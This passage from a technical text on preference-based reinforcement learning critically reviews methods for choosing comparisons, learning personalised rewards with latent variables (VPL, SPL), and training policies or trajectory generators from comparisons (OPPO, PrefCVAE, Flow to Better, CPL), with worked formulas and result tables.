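The experiments don't show that the pairs SENIOR selects are easier for people to compare, because a program with access to the true reward supplied every label. The program can tell two nearly identical clips apart as easily as it can tell a flip from a fall, so the benefit in these experiments must have come from something other than easier comparisons, perhaps from showing more movement that matters to the task. In a further test on two of the tasks, making 10% of the answers wrong lowered the success rate on both. That is a good reason to want clear pairs, but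 nobody measured whether people make fewer mistakes on the ones SENIOR selects.

### Producing clips worth comparing

A selection rule can choose only among clips the agent has already collected. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the agent look for informative experience while it still has comparisons left to request. At each step, a planner simulates possible futures with a learned model of the environment. It favours futures with a high predicted reward and adds a bonus where the networks' predictions differ about the reward, what will happen next or the long-term value.

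To choose pairs from the resulting trajectories, UBP2 scores each pair by adding the average of the reward networks' predictions to their standard deviation. Each prediction is the probability that the first clip beats the second, which can be high even when both clips are poor, so the formula doesn't quite match Nabail and colleagues' description of it as favouring clips with high predicted reward and high uncertainty. The score also depends on the order of the clips. The two flips in the example score 0.97 but would score only 0.67 if they switched places. A pair would score 0.99 without any disagreement if all three networks gave the first clip a 99% chance of beating the second.

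The rule still worked well in practice. On ten simulated robot arm tasks, UBP2's success rate averaged 76% over training, compared with 63% for a version with neither the uncertainty bonuses nor the pair selection rule. Two methods that learn without a model of the environment averaged 61% and 62%. Removing only the pair selection rule hurt more than removing any one of the bonuses. It lowered the average to 69%, though more than a third of that drop came from one task where results varied widely. In a direct comparison on harder tasks, the rule beat both disagreement and entropy sampling, and agents trained with entropy sampling almost never opened a door.

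The budgets ranged from 500 comparisons for closing a door to 10,000 for using a hammer, and a program again supplied the labels. At four seconds per comparison, a person would need about half an hour to label the door task and 11 hours to label the hammer task.

### How the error depends on the number of comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove how the accuracy of a learned reward depends on the data. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a) = \theta^*\cdot\phi(s,a)$, and that people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. For each comparison, let $x_i$ be the difference between the two trajectories' total features, and let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimise the cross-entropy loss, subject to a limit on their size. Then, with probability at least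 $1-\delta$,

$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)(\hat\theta-\theta^*)} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}, \qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top.$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $n$ | number of comparisons |
| $d$ | number of weights to learn |
| $\delta$ | accepted chance that the bound fails |
| $\Sigma$ | how much, and in which features, the compared trajectories differ |
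| $\gamma$ | slope of the logistic curve at the largest lead that the assumptions allow |
| $B$ | upper limit on the length of the weight vector |
| $\lambda$ | small positive number that keeps $\Sigma+\lambda I$ invertible ($I$ is the identity matrix) |
| $C$ | a fixed constant |

If $\lambda$ is small enough to ignore, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Once there are many weights, the number of comparisons required also grows in proportion to the number of weights. Raising the largest possible lead from 1 to 5 cuts $\gamma$ from 0.197 to 0.0066, which multiplies the number of comparisons required by about 870. This is a worst case, in which people's answers are so predictable that each one provides very little information. The theorem doesn't give a value for $C$, so it can be used to work out how the required number grows, but not how many comparisons a particular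 task needs.

The left-hand side of the bound shows why it matters which trajectories people compare. Suppose Hopper's reward depends on two features, height and quality of landing, and the two trajectories in every pair differ by one unit of height but land equally well. The matrix $\Sigma$ then has a 1 for height and a 0 for landing. An error in the landing weight affects the left-hand side only through the small $\lambda$ term, so the theorem places almost no limit on that error, however many comparisons of this kind people make.

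Suppose one pair in ten differs by one unit of landing quality and the rest differ by one unit of height. The entries become 0.1 and 0.9, and the bound on the landing weight is three times as loose as the bound on the height weight. Making the landing bound as tight as the height bound is now would take nine times as many comparisons in the same proportions. Choosing more pairs with different landings would achieve this with far fewer comparisons.

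Zhu, Jordan and Jiao also prove that an agent can do badly by maximising the estimated reward, because it may choose behaviour whose reward is overestimated for lack of comparisons. They recommend a cautious policy that maximises the lowest return compatible with the bound. The comparisons then mainly need to cover what the best policy does, and gaps in covering bad behaviour do less harm.

### Adding to a biased set of comparisons

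Existing sets of comparisons often have such gaps, and the people who supplied the answers may not have judged well. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies how to find the best policy by adding a limited number of new comparisons to an existing set. It describes a rater's competence with two numbers, which measure how consistently the rater picks the trajectory they themselves score higher and how close their idea of the reward is to the true reward.

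Their method, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), uses the existing comparisons to work out how probable different rewards and different models of the environment are. It then repeats three steps:

1. Draw two guesses at random according to these probabilities, each consisting of a reward and a model of the environment.
2. Compute the best policy for each guess and run both policies once.
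3. Ask the rater which of the two trajectories is better, and update the probabilities.

After the last comparison, PSPL returns the policy that is best under the most probable guess. This procedure focuses the comparisons on policies that might still be the best. If the only remaining uncertainty is which of two bad policies is worse, neither guess will lead PSPL to run them.

Agnihotri and colleagues prove that, for an existing set of a given size, the final policy's expected shortfall is at most of the order of

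$$\sqrt{\frac{S^2 A H^3}{K}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the length of a run and $K$ the number of new comparisons. The full bound also shrinks exponentially as the existing set grows. Agnihotri and colleagues remark that the guarantee gets worse if the existing trajectories rarely visit some states and actions, but their formula has no term for this. It includes only the size of the set and a limit on the rater's error rate. A huge set of comparisons that never involves a landing can't teach an agent how to land, so the result presumably relies on adequate coverage.

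PSPL found better policies than two earlier methods in experiments on two small control problems, with simulated raters and 1,000 existing comparisons. One of the earlier methods started without those comparisons, so the test against it was uneven. PSPL also needs estimates of the rater's competence.

### Learning from steps that nobody judged

Under the bound for linear rewards, a reward with fewer weights can be learned from fewer comparisons. An agent's experience contains far more steps than people will ever judge, and a network can use those steps to learn how the environment works, which leaves less to learn from the comparisons.

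Metcalf and colleagues do this with a temporal consistency task. Part of the reward network turns the current state and action into a vector. A simple predictor uses this vector to estimate the network's encoding of the next state. The loss is the negative cosine similarity between the estimate and the encoding of the actual next state. In a contrastive version, the predictor must pick the true next state from a batch of candidates. A linear layer turns the vector for each state and action into a reward. Actions with similar consequences should get similar vectors, so a label that involves one of them also affects the rewards of the others.

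The method, called REED, trains on all the agent's stored experience before each round of questions. Metcalf and colleagues claim that it then performs as well with 50 labels as existing methods do with 500. A program supplied all the labels, and the table shows the average return over ten runs as a share of the return with the true reward.

| Task | PEBBLE, 500 labels | PEBBLE, 50 labels | REED, 50 labels | Contrastive REED, 50 labels |
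|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 74% | 21% | 66% | 62% |
| Four-legged robot | 56% | 38% | 65% | 31% |
| Running "cheetah" | 86% | 35% | 63% | 70% |

With 50 labels each, REED clearly beats PEBBLE, except for the contrastive version on the four-legged robot. The claim that REED needs only a tenth of the labels holds only on that robot, and only for the non-contrastive version. On the other two tasks, REED with 50 labels comes fairly close to PEBBLE with 500 but doesn't match it. The abstract also reports 83% for the four-legged robot, but the detailed results list that figure for Meta-Reward-Net. The claim held up better when the agents saw camera images. Metcalf and colleagues report that REED, with a tenth of the labels, then beat PEBBLE on all the walking and running tasks, by 53% to 36% on one of them.

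They also tested whether another training task would help as much. With 50 labels and camera images, training the walker's reward network to recognise altered versions of the same image had almost no effect (5.6% compared with 5.5%), so the benefit seems to come from learning what actions lead to.

Results were weaker on robot arm tasks, where successive observations look much alike. The version based on cosine similarity often collapsed, meaning that the network gave every state the same encoding. This makes the next state trivial to predict, but the reward can then no longer depend on differences between states. The contrastive version avoided collapse, but its gains were usually smaller than on the walking tasks.

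The offline method of Yang and colleagues goes further and pre-trains the policy too, which leaves the comparisons mainly to find the vector $z$ that stands for the task. It estimates how often the agent will later reach each state and action if it starts with action $a$ in state $s$, counting distant visits less. It represents this quantity as a product of two learned vectors,

$$F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s',a'),$$

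where $(s',a')$ is the later state and action. An action's value is the sum of these discounted visits, each multiplied by the reward at the place visited. Given the $z$ for a particular reward, the value is therefore just $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$, with no further learning.

On four tasks with a four-legged robot, reducing the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%. A program labeled those comparisons, but the method also did well with human labels. On two tasks with a simulated hand and a pen, it scored 70 and 89, compared with 76 and 75 for the better of two competing methods. On a button-pressing task, it succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 70% for the best competitor.

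Pre-training can't make up for missing experience, however. In one set of tasks, an agent had to move a point mass to a corner of a square. With 2,000 comparisons, Yang and colleagues' method scored 927 for the top left corner and only 6 for the bottom right. They attribute the failure mainly to the recordings, in which the agent rarely visits the bottom right. Other pre-trained methods given the true reward scored at most 236 there, so better labels alone would probably not have solved the problem.

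### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model can answer many more questions than a person would. An earlier system, RL-VLM-F, gives the model a description of the task and two images from the agent's experience. It first prompts the model to analyze the images, then prompts it again to turn the analysis into a preference label.

People tend to find comparing two items easier than ranking several, but a model can rank a group of images in a single query. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had the vision-language model GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five images by progress on a task. A ranking of five images implies ten pairwise preferences that are always consistent with each other, which ten separate answers might not be.

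To learn from rankings, they used the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining item. If $R_1$ is the predicted reward of the top item, $R_2$ that of the next and so on, the probability of a ranking of $K$ items is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{R_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{R_j}}.$$

With two items, the Plackett-Luce ranking model is the same as the Bradley-Terry model. If three images have predicted rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.665 × 0.731, or 49%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, which is 0.72 here.

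One can also split a ranking into pairs and use the ordinary cross-entropy loss. This counts "A beats C" as separate evidence, although it already follows from "A beats B" and "B beats C". Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that both approaches find the right weights given enough data, but that the full ranking loss uses large samples more efficiently.

Katkuri and colleagues trained agents on three robot arm tasks, and their best Plackett-Luce configuration reached an average final success rate of 86%. On each task, at least one of the three ranking lengths did about as well as the alternatives or better, but choosing the best length afterwards weakens this evidence because it gives the ranking method three chances to do well. On two of the three tasks, the most successful preference-learning method used rankings, either whole or split into pairs.

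These success rates don't show how many of the model's labels were correct, since an agent may learn a task despite some wrong labels or fail for other reasons. Because the model ranked still images, its labels could reflect how far the arm had got but not how quickly or smoothly it moved.

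## How does the loss train a decoder?

Choosing better pairs doesn't help when the people comparing them want different things. Suppose one viewer wants Hopper to flip as high as possible and another cares only about the landing. If they compare a high flip that ends in a stumble with a low flip that ends cleanly, they will give opposite answers. A reward model with no information about who is answering can do no better than predict a 50% chance of each answer.

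A latent variable can supply that information. It is a short vector $z$ whose entries have no meaning assigned in advance. An encoder network computes $z$ from data, such as a viewer's earlier answers. A decoder network then turns $z$ and some context, such as the robot's current state, into a reward, an action or a whole trajectory. The comparisons train the decoder differently for each type of output.

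### A reward for each person

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, VPL, whose decoder outputs a reward that depends on both the state and the latent $z$ of the person judging it. The probability that this person prefers state A to state B still follows the Bradley-Terry model, but A's lead is now $\hat r(A,z)-\hat r(B,z)$. Partial returns could replace the two rewards if people compared segments.

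The encoder reads several comparisons by the same person. A few answers leave some doubt about what the person wants, so the encoder outputs a bell curve for each entry of $z$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, instead of a single value. Each training step draws a $z$ from these curves and uses it to predict one of the person's choices. The loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log P(\text{the person's choice}\mid z)\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

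The first term is the cross-entropy loss. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, weighted by $\beta$. It measures how far the encoder's curves are from the standard bell curve, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one entry of $z$ it equals $\tfrac12(\mu^2+s^2-1-\log s^2)$, which is 0.82 if $\mu = 1$ and $s = 0.5$. This penalty keeps everyone's latents in the same region, so that a random draw from the standard curve should represent a plausible person.

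The clips and the answers stay fixed during training. The gradient passes from the predicted probability into the decoder and then through $z$ into the encoder. Suppose $z$ has one entry and the decoder gives the high flip a lead of $wz$, where $w$ is a learned weight. With $w = 2$, a viewer at $z = 1$ has an 88% chance of choosing the high flip and a viewer at $z = -1$ has a 12% chance. If these are the two viewers from before, the loss is 0.13 for each of them, compared with 0.69 for a model that can't distinguish them and predicts 50% for both. If the encoder still places both at $z = 0$, the gradient pushes one viewer's $z$ up and the other's down.

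The agent's policy also takes $z$ as an input. It is trained on latents drawn from a standard normal distribution, each paired with the matching rewards. For a new person, the system collects a few comparisons, computes $z$ from them and runs the same policy with no further training.

Because comparisons don't determine the scale of the rewards, different latents can have very different reward scales, which makes it hard to train a single policy on all of them. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace a state's reward with the average probability that the person would prefer that state to others in the dataset. This average is between 0 and 1 for every latent, and using it raised the success rate in a simulated maze.

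In that maze, simulated users wanted the agent to go to different places. A standard reward model averaged their preferences, which sent the agent to the wrong goal. With VPL, the agent did about as well as one given each user's true goal. VPL also beat the standard model when a robot had to put a box or a bowl where a particular user wanted it. When the method picked the questions whose answers would reveal most about $z$, the agent needed half as many answers to perform equally well.

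Poddar and colleagues also trained reward models for language models. They simulated two types of user, one that chose the more helpful of two responses and one that chose the more honest. VPL built on GPT-2, a small language model, predicted 75% of the choices correctly, compared with 50% for a standard reward model. With four types of user, VPL predicted 61% correctly and the standard model 53%.

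The researchers had filtered out the pairs on which all users agreed, so in the test with two types of user, a single reward could hardly beat chance. This makes the test good for checking whether the encoder can tell users apart, but it exaggerates how much VPL would help with ordinary data. The users also answered two to eight questions from a fixed set. VPL still outperformed the other methods when a quarter of these answers were reversed. With half of them reversed, the answers contained no information about the user, and VPL did as well as the standard model.

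### When the decoder ignores the latent

VPL can also fail when the answers are informative. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the encoder sometimes outputs the same bell curves for every user, and the decoder's rewards stop depending on $z$. This failure, called posterior collapse, leaves VPL with a single reward model for everyone.

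With the two viewers of the backflip, training can get stuck there. If $w$ is 0, changing $z$ has no effect on the loss, so the encoder gets no gradient from the answers. If $z$ is unrelated to who is answering, the two viewers' gradients on $w$ cancel on average, so training doesn't push the decoder to use $z$. Neither network can improve until the other has started to. Meanwhile, the Kullback-Leibler penalty still pulls the encoder's output towards the standard bell curve.

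Kim and Kim suggest two reasons why this happens with language. People's choices between texts are noisy and hard to compress into a short vector, so $z$ is unreliable early in training and the decoder learns to ignore it. The decoder also receives the complete prompt and response, which may be enough to predict many choices without $z$.

They diagnosed the problem by inventing, for every user, another user who made the opposite choices. Reversing the choices flipped the sign of the mean $\mu$ and left the variance unchanged when VPL worked, but changed neither when it had collapsed.

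Their own method, SPL, makes this symmetry part of the training. If $\mu'$ is the mean for the mirror-image user, and $\ell$ and $\ell'$ are the logarithms of the two variances, the encoder gets the additional loss

$$L_{\text{guide}} = \tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu')\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell')\big),$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\eta$ balances the two terms. The first term is 1 if both users get the same mean and 0 if they get opposite means. A collapsed encoder therefore pays a penalty even when the decoder makes no use of $z$.

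This loss uses a cosine, which depends only on direction, so tiny means that point in opposite directions satisfy it almost as well as large ones. The loss's gradient also reaches only the encoder, so the loss cannot by itself make the decoder use $z$. SPL therefore changes the decoder as well, giving $z$ more influence on the reward when it contains a strong signal about the user and less when the signal is uncertain.

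People's tastes may not follow a bell curve, so a further component reshapes the curve through a series of learned shifts and scalings. The encoder outputs an extra vector $c$ for the user and $c'$ for the mirror image. To help preserve the symmetry, the shifts are controlled only by $\tfrac12(c-c')$, which changes sign when the choices are swapped, and the scalings only by $\tfrac12(c+c')$, which stays the same.

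Kim and Kim tested SPL on simulated users who chose responses by GPT-4's scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They used Llama 3 language models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. An entry of $z$ counts as active if its mean varies noticeably between users.

| Users and model size | Standard reward model: correct | VPL: correct | SPL: correct | VPL: active entries | SPL: active entries |
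|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, 3 billion | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% | 88% | 93% |
| Two types, 8 billion | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% | 91% | 97% |
| Four types, 3 billion | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% | 0% | 82% |
| Four types, 8 billion | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% | 0% | 96% |

With four user types, VPL collapsed completely and SPL gained about five percentage points. Training time on the larger model rose by less than 1%.

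The results for two types of users are harder to explain by collapse, because about 90% of VPL's latent entries were active and VPL still predicted choices no better than the standard model. The encoder's output apparently varied between users without helping the decoder much. SPL improved on VPL by only about one point. The standard model's 62% accuracy is well above the 50% that Poddar and colleagues reported for their two types, so the two studies probably used different pairs or mixes of users.

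Weakening the Kullback-Leibler penalty did not prevent collapse. With two types, VPL collapsed on both models at the weakest penalty and kept most of its entries active when the penalty was ten times as strong. SPL did not collapse at any of the three strengths tested.

### Actions that follow a preferred latent

A decoder can also output the agent's actions, which makes it a policy. In *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023), the latent describes a trajectory instead of a person. The paper's method, OPPO, learns offline and has no separate reward model, because Kang, Shi and colleagues suspect that reducing people's preferences to one number per step loses information.

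OPPO's encoder $I$ turns a whole recorded trajectory $\tau$ into a latent $z = I(\tau)$. The policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ then has to reproduce the trajectory from that latent. If $\tau_z$ is the trajectory that the policy produces when given $z$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{HIM}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\ell(I(\tau), I(\tau_z)) + \ell(\tau, \tau_z)\big],$$

where $\ell$ measures the difference between two vectors or two trajectories. HIM stands for hindsight information matching. The first term asks the two trajectories to have the same latent, and the second asks them to be the same. Kang and colleagues note that the second term is enough in practice, since a good copy also has the right latent. None of this requires a preference label, so the policy can learn from every recording, good or bad.

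The comparisons serve to find a latent $z^*$ that stands for the ideal trajectory. If $z^+$ is the latent of the preferred trajectory in a pair and $z^-$ that of the other, the loss is

$$L_{\text{PM}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ \lVert z^*-z^+\rVert - \lVert z^*-z^-\rVert + m\big)\big].$$

This is a hinge loss in which a trajectory's score is its closeness to $z^*$. If $z^*$ is 5 away from the preferred trajectory and 2 away from the other, and the margin $m$ is 1, the loss is 4. The loss falls to zero once the preferred trajectory is closer to $z^*$ than the other by at least 1. Kang and colleagues assume that people judge trajectories this way, by comparing each with an ideal one. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had made a similar assumption about a target policy.

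The loss updates $z^*$ and the encoder, but its gradient does not reach the policy. The policy is trained only to reproduce recordings, and the comparisons determine which latent it is given afterwards. The comparisons also affect the policy indirectly, because they change how the encoder arranges the trajectories.

Training $z^*$ alone would often not be enough. By the triangle inequality, the difference between the distances from $z^*$ to $z^+$ and from $z^*$ to $z^-$ cannot exceed the distance between $z^+$ and $z^-$. If $z^+$ and $z^-$ are only 0.3 apart, no choice of $z^*$ can satisfy a margin of 1, so the encoder has to move them apart. When Kang and colleagues stopped the preference loss from changing the encoder, the average score on three datasets fell from 67 to 61, where 100 is roughly expert level. Good and bad trajectories also became mixed in the latent space.

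On nine datasets from simulated walking and running robots, the policy averaged a score of 80 when given $z^*$. It averaged 50 when given the latent of the worst recorded trajectory and 65 when given that of the best, so the search for $z^*$ did more than pick out a good recording.

The fairest comparison is with Decision Transformer, an offline method with a similar policy network, trained on rewards from a standard reward model. It averaged 76 with these learned rewards and 79 with the true reward. OPPO's advantage over the learned-reward version came entirely from Hopper, where OPPO averaged 94 against 80. On the two-legged walker, OPPO did slightly worse, averaging 87 against 90.

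A program supplied the labels in these experiments. OPPO's average score on Hopper was 94 with 50,000 labels and 84 with 500. On one of the three Hopper datasets, the score fell from 89 to 60 with 1,000 labels and to 69 with 500, so Kang and colleagues' claim that the method is robust to the number of labels seems overstated.

OPPO also did well with human labels. Kang and colleagues used the answers people had given for Preference Transformer, which learns a reward from a clip's history. On Hopper and the walker, OPPO averaged 96 and Preference Transformer 84. On two robot arm tasks, the averages were 89 and 75. The two methods also trained different kinds of policy, so it is hard to know how much of OPPO's advantage came from avoiding a reward model.

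### Trajectories in a chosen order

Cao, Schumann and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Generative Trajectory Prediction via Weak Preference Alignment*, use a decoder that outputs trajectories. They want to predict what other road users will do so that a self-driving car can plan around them. A standard predictor can produce several futures for a nearby car, but the latent behind each one has no clear meaning, so the planner can't use it to get a prediction for that car driving faster than usual.

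PrefCVAE builds on a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) and ties one entry of its latent vector to speed. During training, the CVAE's encoder compresses a scene and what happened next into the latent vector, and the decoder reconstructs what happened next from the scene and that vector. To make a prediction, the system leaves out the encoder and samples or chooses a latent vector for the decoder.

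PrefCVAE adds a comparison between two trajectories that the decoder has just generated. The program draws two latent values $z^0 < z^1$ between 0 and 1, the decoder turns each into a trajectory, $\hat y^0$ and $\hat y^1$, and a formula $m$ computes the average speed of each. The speeds should be in the same order as the latents. A soft version of the judgement is

$$\hat P = \frac{(z^1-z^0)\,\sigma\big(\eta\,[m(\hat y^0)-m(\hat y^1)]\big) + z^0}{z^0+z^1},$$

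where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\eta$ sets how sensitive the judgement is to speed. The loss is

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\left[\hat P \log\frac{z^0}{z^0+z^1} + (1-\hat P)\log\frac{z^1}{z^0+z^1}\right].$$

With latents of 0.2 and 0.6, the two fractions inside the logarithms are 0.25 and 0.75. If the trajectory for 0.2 is much slower, as it should be, $\sigma$ is close to 0 and $\hat P$ is close to 0.25. The loss is then

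$$-(0.25\log 0.25 + 0.75\log 0.75) = 0.56.$$

If that trajectory is much faster, $\hat P$ is close to 0.75 and the loss rises to 1.11. Cao and colleagues chose $\eta$ so that a speed difference of $\Delta v$ metres per second gives $\sigma(0.5\,\Delta v)$, which produces the following intermediate values.

| Trajectory for 0.2, compared with the one for 0.6 | $\hat P$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s slower | 0.27 | 0.59 |
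| 2 m/s slower | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Same speed | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 2 m/s faster | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| 6 m/s faster | 0.73 | 1.09 |

The formula looks like cross-entropy, but $\hat P$ appears in it only to the first power. Substituting one equation into the other gives

$$L_{\text{pref}} = w\,\sigma\big(\eta\,[m(\hat y^0)-m(\hat y^1)]\big) + \text{const}, \qquad w = \frac{r-1}{r+1}\log r, \quad r = \frac{z^1}{z^0}.$$

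For each pair of latents, this has the same shape as Soft-TAC, so the largest mistakes get only a weak correction.

The weight $w$ depends on the ratio of the latents, not their difference. It is 0.55 for the pair 0.2 and 0.6. The pair 0.1 and 0.2 has the same difference as the pair 0.8 and 0.9, but its weight is 0.23 rather than 0.007. Training therefore enforces the order much more strongly at the lower end of the scale, although the unusually fast drivers at the upper end may matter more for planning.

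The word "preference" is slightly misleading here, because ranking the trajectories by speed doesn't reflect anyone's preference. The loss also reverses the roles in reward learning, where the answer to each comparison is fixed and the model's scores change to fit it. In PrefCVAE, the order of the latents is fixed, and training changes the decoder's trajectories until their speeds fit that order. The gradient runs from the loss through the speed formula to the positions along each trajectory, and then into the decoder.

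| | VPL | OPPO | PrefCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder's output | Rewards | Actions | Trajectories |
| What the loss compares | Rewards of two states for one person | Distances of two trajectories from $z^*$ | Speeds of two generated trajectories |
| What stays fixed | The states and the person's answer | The recorded trajectories and the answer | The two latents and the speed formula |
| Where the gradient goes | Decoder and encoder | $z^*$ and encoder | Decoder and the network that reads the scene |
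| What it doesn't reach | – | Decoder | Encoder of the latent |

PrefCVAE's encoder still learns to match how the decoder uses the latent, because the CVAE's ordinary loss trains it to produce latents from which the decoder can reconstruct the trajectory. When Cao and colleagues generated trajectories from nine latent values and encoded them, the average encoded value for each differed from the original by only about 0.01. They have not tested this on recorded trajectories.

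The full training loss is the ordinary loss plus $L_{\text{pref}}$ multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. To imitate a judge who answers only some questions, the program evaluates each pair with probability $\nu$. It also uses only pairs in which both predicted speeds differ from the car's recorded speed by more than 30%, since those comparisons give the clearest signal.

The test used an existing predictor, AgentFormer, and nuScenes, a collection of recorded traffic scenes. The model had to predict the next 6 seconds of movement from the previous 1.5 seconds. For each of 9,041 road users, the researchers set the latent to 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. They counted a violation if any higher value produced a slower trajectory than a lower one.

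| | Without preference loss | With preference loss ($\nu = 0.125$) |
|---|---|---|
| Road users with a violation | 82.28% | 0.10% |
| Average speed at the slowest and fastest latent setting | 6.32 and 6.34 m/s | 3.74 and 8.76 m/s |
| Average error of the best of five predictions | 2.62 m | 2.66 m |
| Error at the end of the 6 seconds | 5.62 m | 5.76 m |

The latent now controls speed almost perfectly, with only a small drop in accuracy. But these figures come from the best of three training runs. Averaged over the runs, the share of violations stayed high at every value of $\nu$, because some runs never learned the order. Cao and colleagues picked the best run by its violations on separate validation data, not by its test results, and a user could detect a failed run the same way and start again. They suspect that runs fail because the encoder gets no gradient from the preference loss, so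 the two losses can change the decoder in conflicting ways.

Fewer evaluated pairs are enough if each is weighted more heavily. The best run learned the order whenever $\lambda\nu$ was at least 1.6. With 5% of the pairs evaluated, it had violations for 0.21% of road users at $\lambda = 32$ and for 46% at $\lambda = 8$.

A person could not directly replace the speed formula that compared trajectories in every experiment. The formula is exact and differentiable, so it shows which trajectory is faster and how a small change at each point would alter the speed. Someone who says that one car drives more aggressively than another provides no such derivative. The 5% figure also doesn't mean that a few human answers would be enough, because the decoder keeps generating new pairs throughout training.

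Cao and colleagues describe three ways to use human labels but have not tried any of them:

- Train a reward model on people's comparisons, freeze it and put it in place of the speed formula. The decoder would then be only as good as that model.
- Encode the two generated trajectories again and use the human answer as the target for their latents. The gradient would go into the encoder.
- Train the decoder to find the labelled pair more likely when each trajectory goes with the latent that the person's answer implies than when the two are swapped. This resembles the losses on policy likelihoods that the next section covers.

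Speed is also an easy attribute to test, because anyone can calculate it without asking people. The method would be more useful for qualities such as aggressiveness, where people can compare two cars but have no natural unit. The researchers didn't check whether the fastest and slowest trajectories look like real driving.

### Generating a better trajectory from a worse one

*Flow to Better* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also generates trajectories, but without a latent that stands for a person or a speed. Its decoder takes a poor trajectory and produces a better one. The decoder is a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a realistic result remains.

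To train it, a program takes a pair with a worse trajectory $\tau^0$ and a better one $\tau^1$, and adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the better one. The network has to work out what the noise was:

$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^1_t, \tau^0, t)\rVert^2,$$

where $\tau^1_t$ is the better trajectory with noise at level $t$ and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate. This loss contains no probability of a preference and no margin. The comparisons matter only because they determine which trajectory is the input and which is the target.

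A diffusion model needs far more pairs than the 15 or 30 labels that Zhang and colleagues collected for each task. They therefore used the labels and the usual Bradley-Terry formula to train a model that scores whole trajectories. They sorted the unlabelled recordings by score into blocks, from worst to best, and trained the diffusion model on pairs from neighbouring blocks. The diffusion model then improved the highest-scoring recordings in several passes, and a policy learned by imitating the results.

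On one Hopper dataset, the improved trajectories had an average return of 3,079, up from 1,441 for the original recordings. The best improved trajectory reached 3,295, only slightly above the best recording at 3,189. So the method mostly brought ordinary trajectories up to the level of the best ones. The generated movements also stayed close to what the simulator would have produced.

With 15 labels per task, the resulting policies scored an average of 86 on six walking and running datasets, compared with 80 for the best competing preference-based method. On five robot arm tasks with 30 labels each, they succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 37% for the best competitor. On one of those tasks, picking up a nut and placing it on a peg, Flow to Better succeeded only 2% of the time.

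Training with human labels would probably take more labels than these counts. A program supplied the labels by adding up the true reward over entire trajectories, which are harder for people to compare than short clips. Training also takes about two days on a powerful graphics card.

*Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* (2024) applies a related idea to short sequences of actions. The method samples a sequence from an existing policy, then makes it more like the sequences preferred in comparisons, without changing the policy. In tests on 12 offline datasets, again with a program judging the comparisons, it did particularly well when the recordings came from a mediocre policy.

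## Can comparisons train a policy or a world model without a reward model?

OPPO, the method of Kang and colleagues, has no separate reward model, but its preference loss does not update the policy. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) applies the cross-entropy loss to the policy's action probabilities, so each comparison makes the actions in the preferred clip more likely relative to those in the other.

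### From regret to action probabilities

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, build on the regret model. Regret is a sum of advantages with the sign reversed, where the advantage $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ compares an action with optimal behaviour. If $\sigma^+$ is the preferred segment and $\sigma^-$ the other, the preferred segment's lead is

$$d = \sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\sigma^-}\gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

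One could train a network to predict advantages from this lead and then look for a policy that picks actions with high advantage. But an ordinary network can output numbers that are not valid advantages. For example, it could give every action in a state an advantage of −5, even though the best action must have an advantage of 0.

Hejna and colleagues get around this with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied. The agent maximises

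$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The term $-\log\pi$ is large for actions the agent rarely takes, and the temperature $\alpha$ sets how much the bonus counts. With the bonus included in the values, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q^*(s,a')/\alpha}}, \qquad V^*(s) = \alpha\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q^*(s,a')/\alpha}.$$

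The denominator on the left is therefore $e^{V^*/\alpha}$, which gives

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

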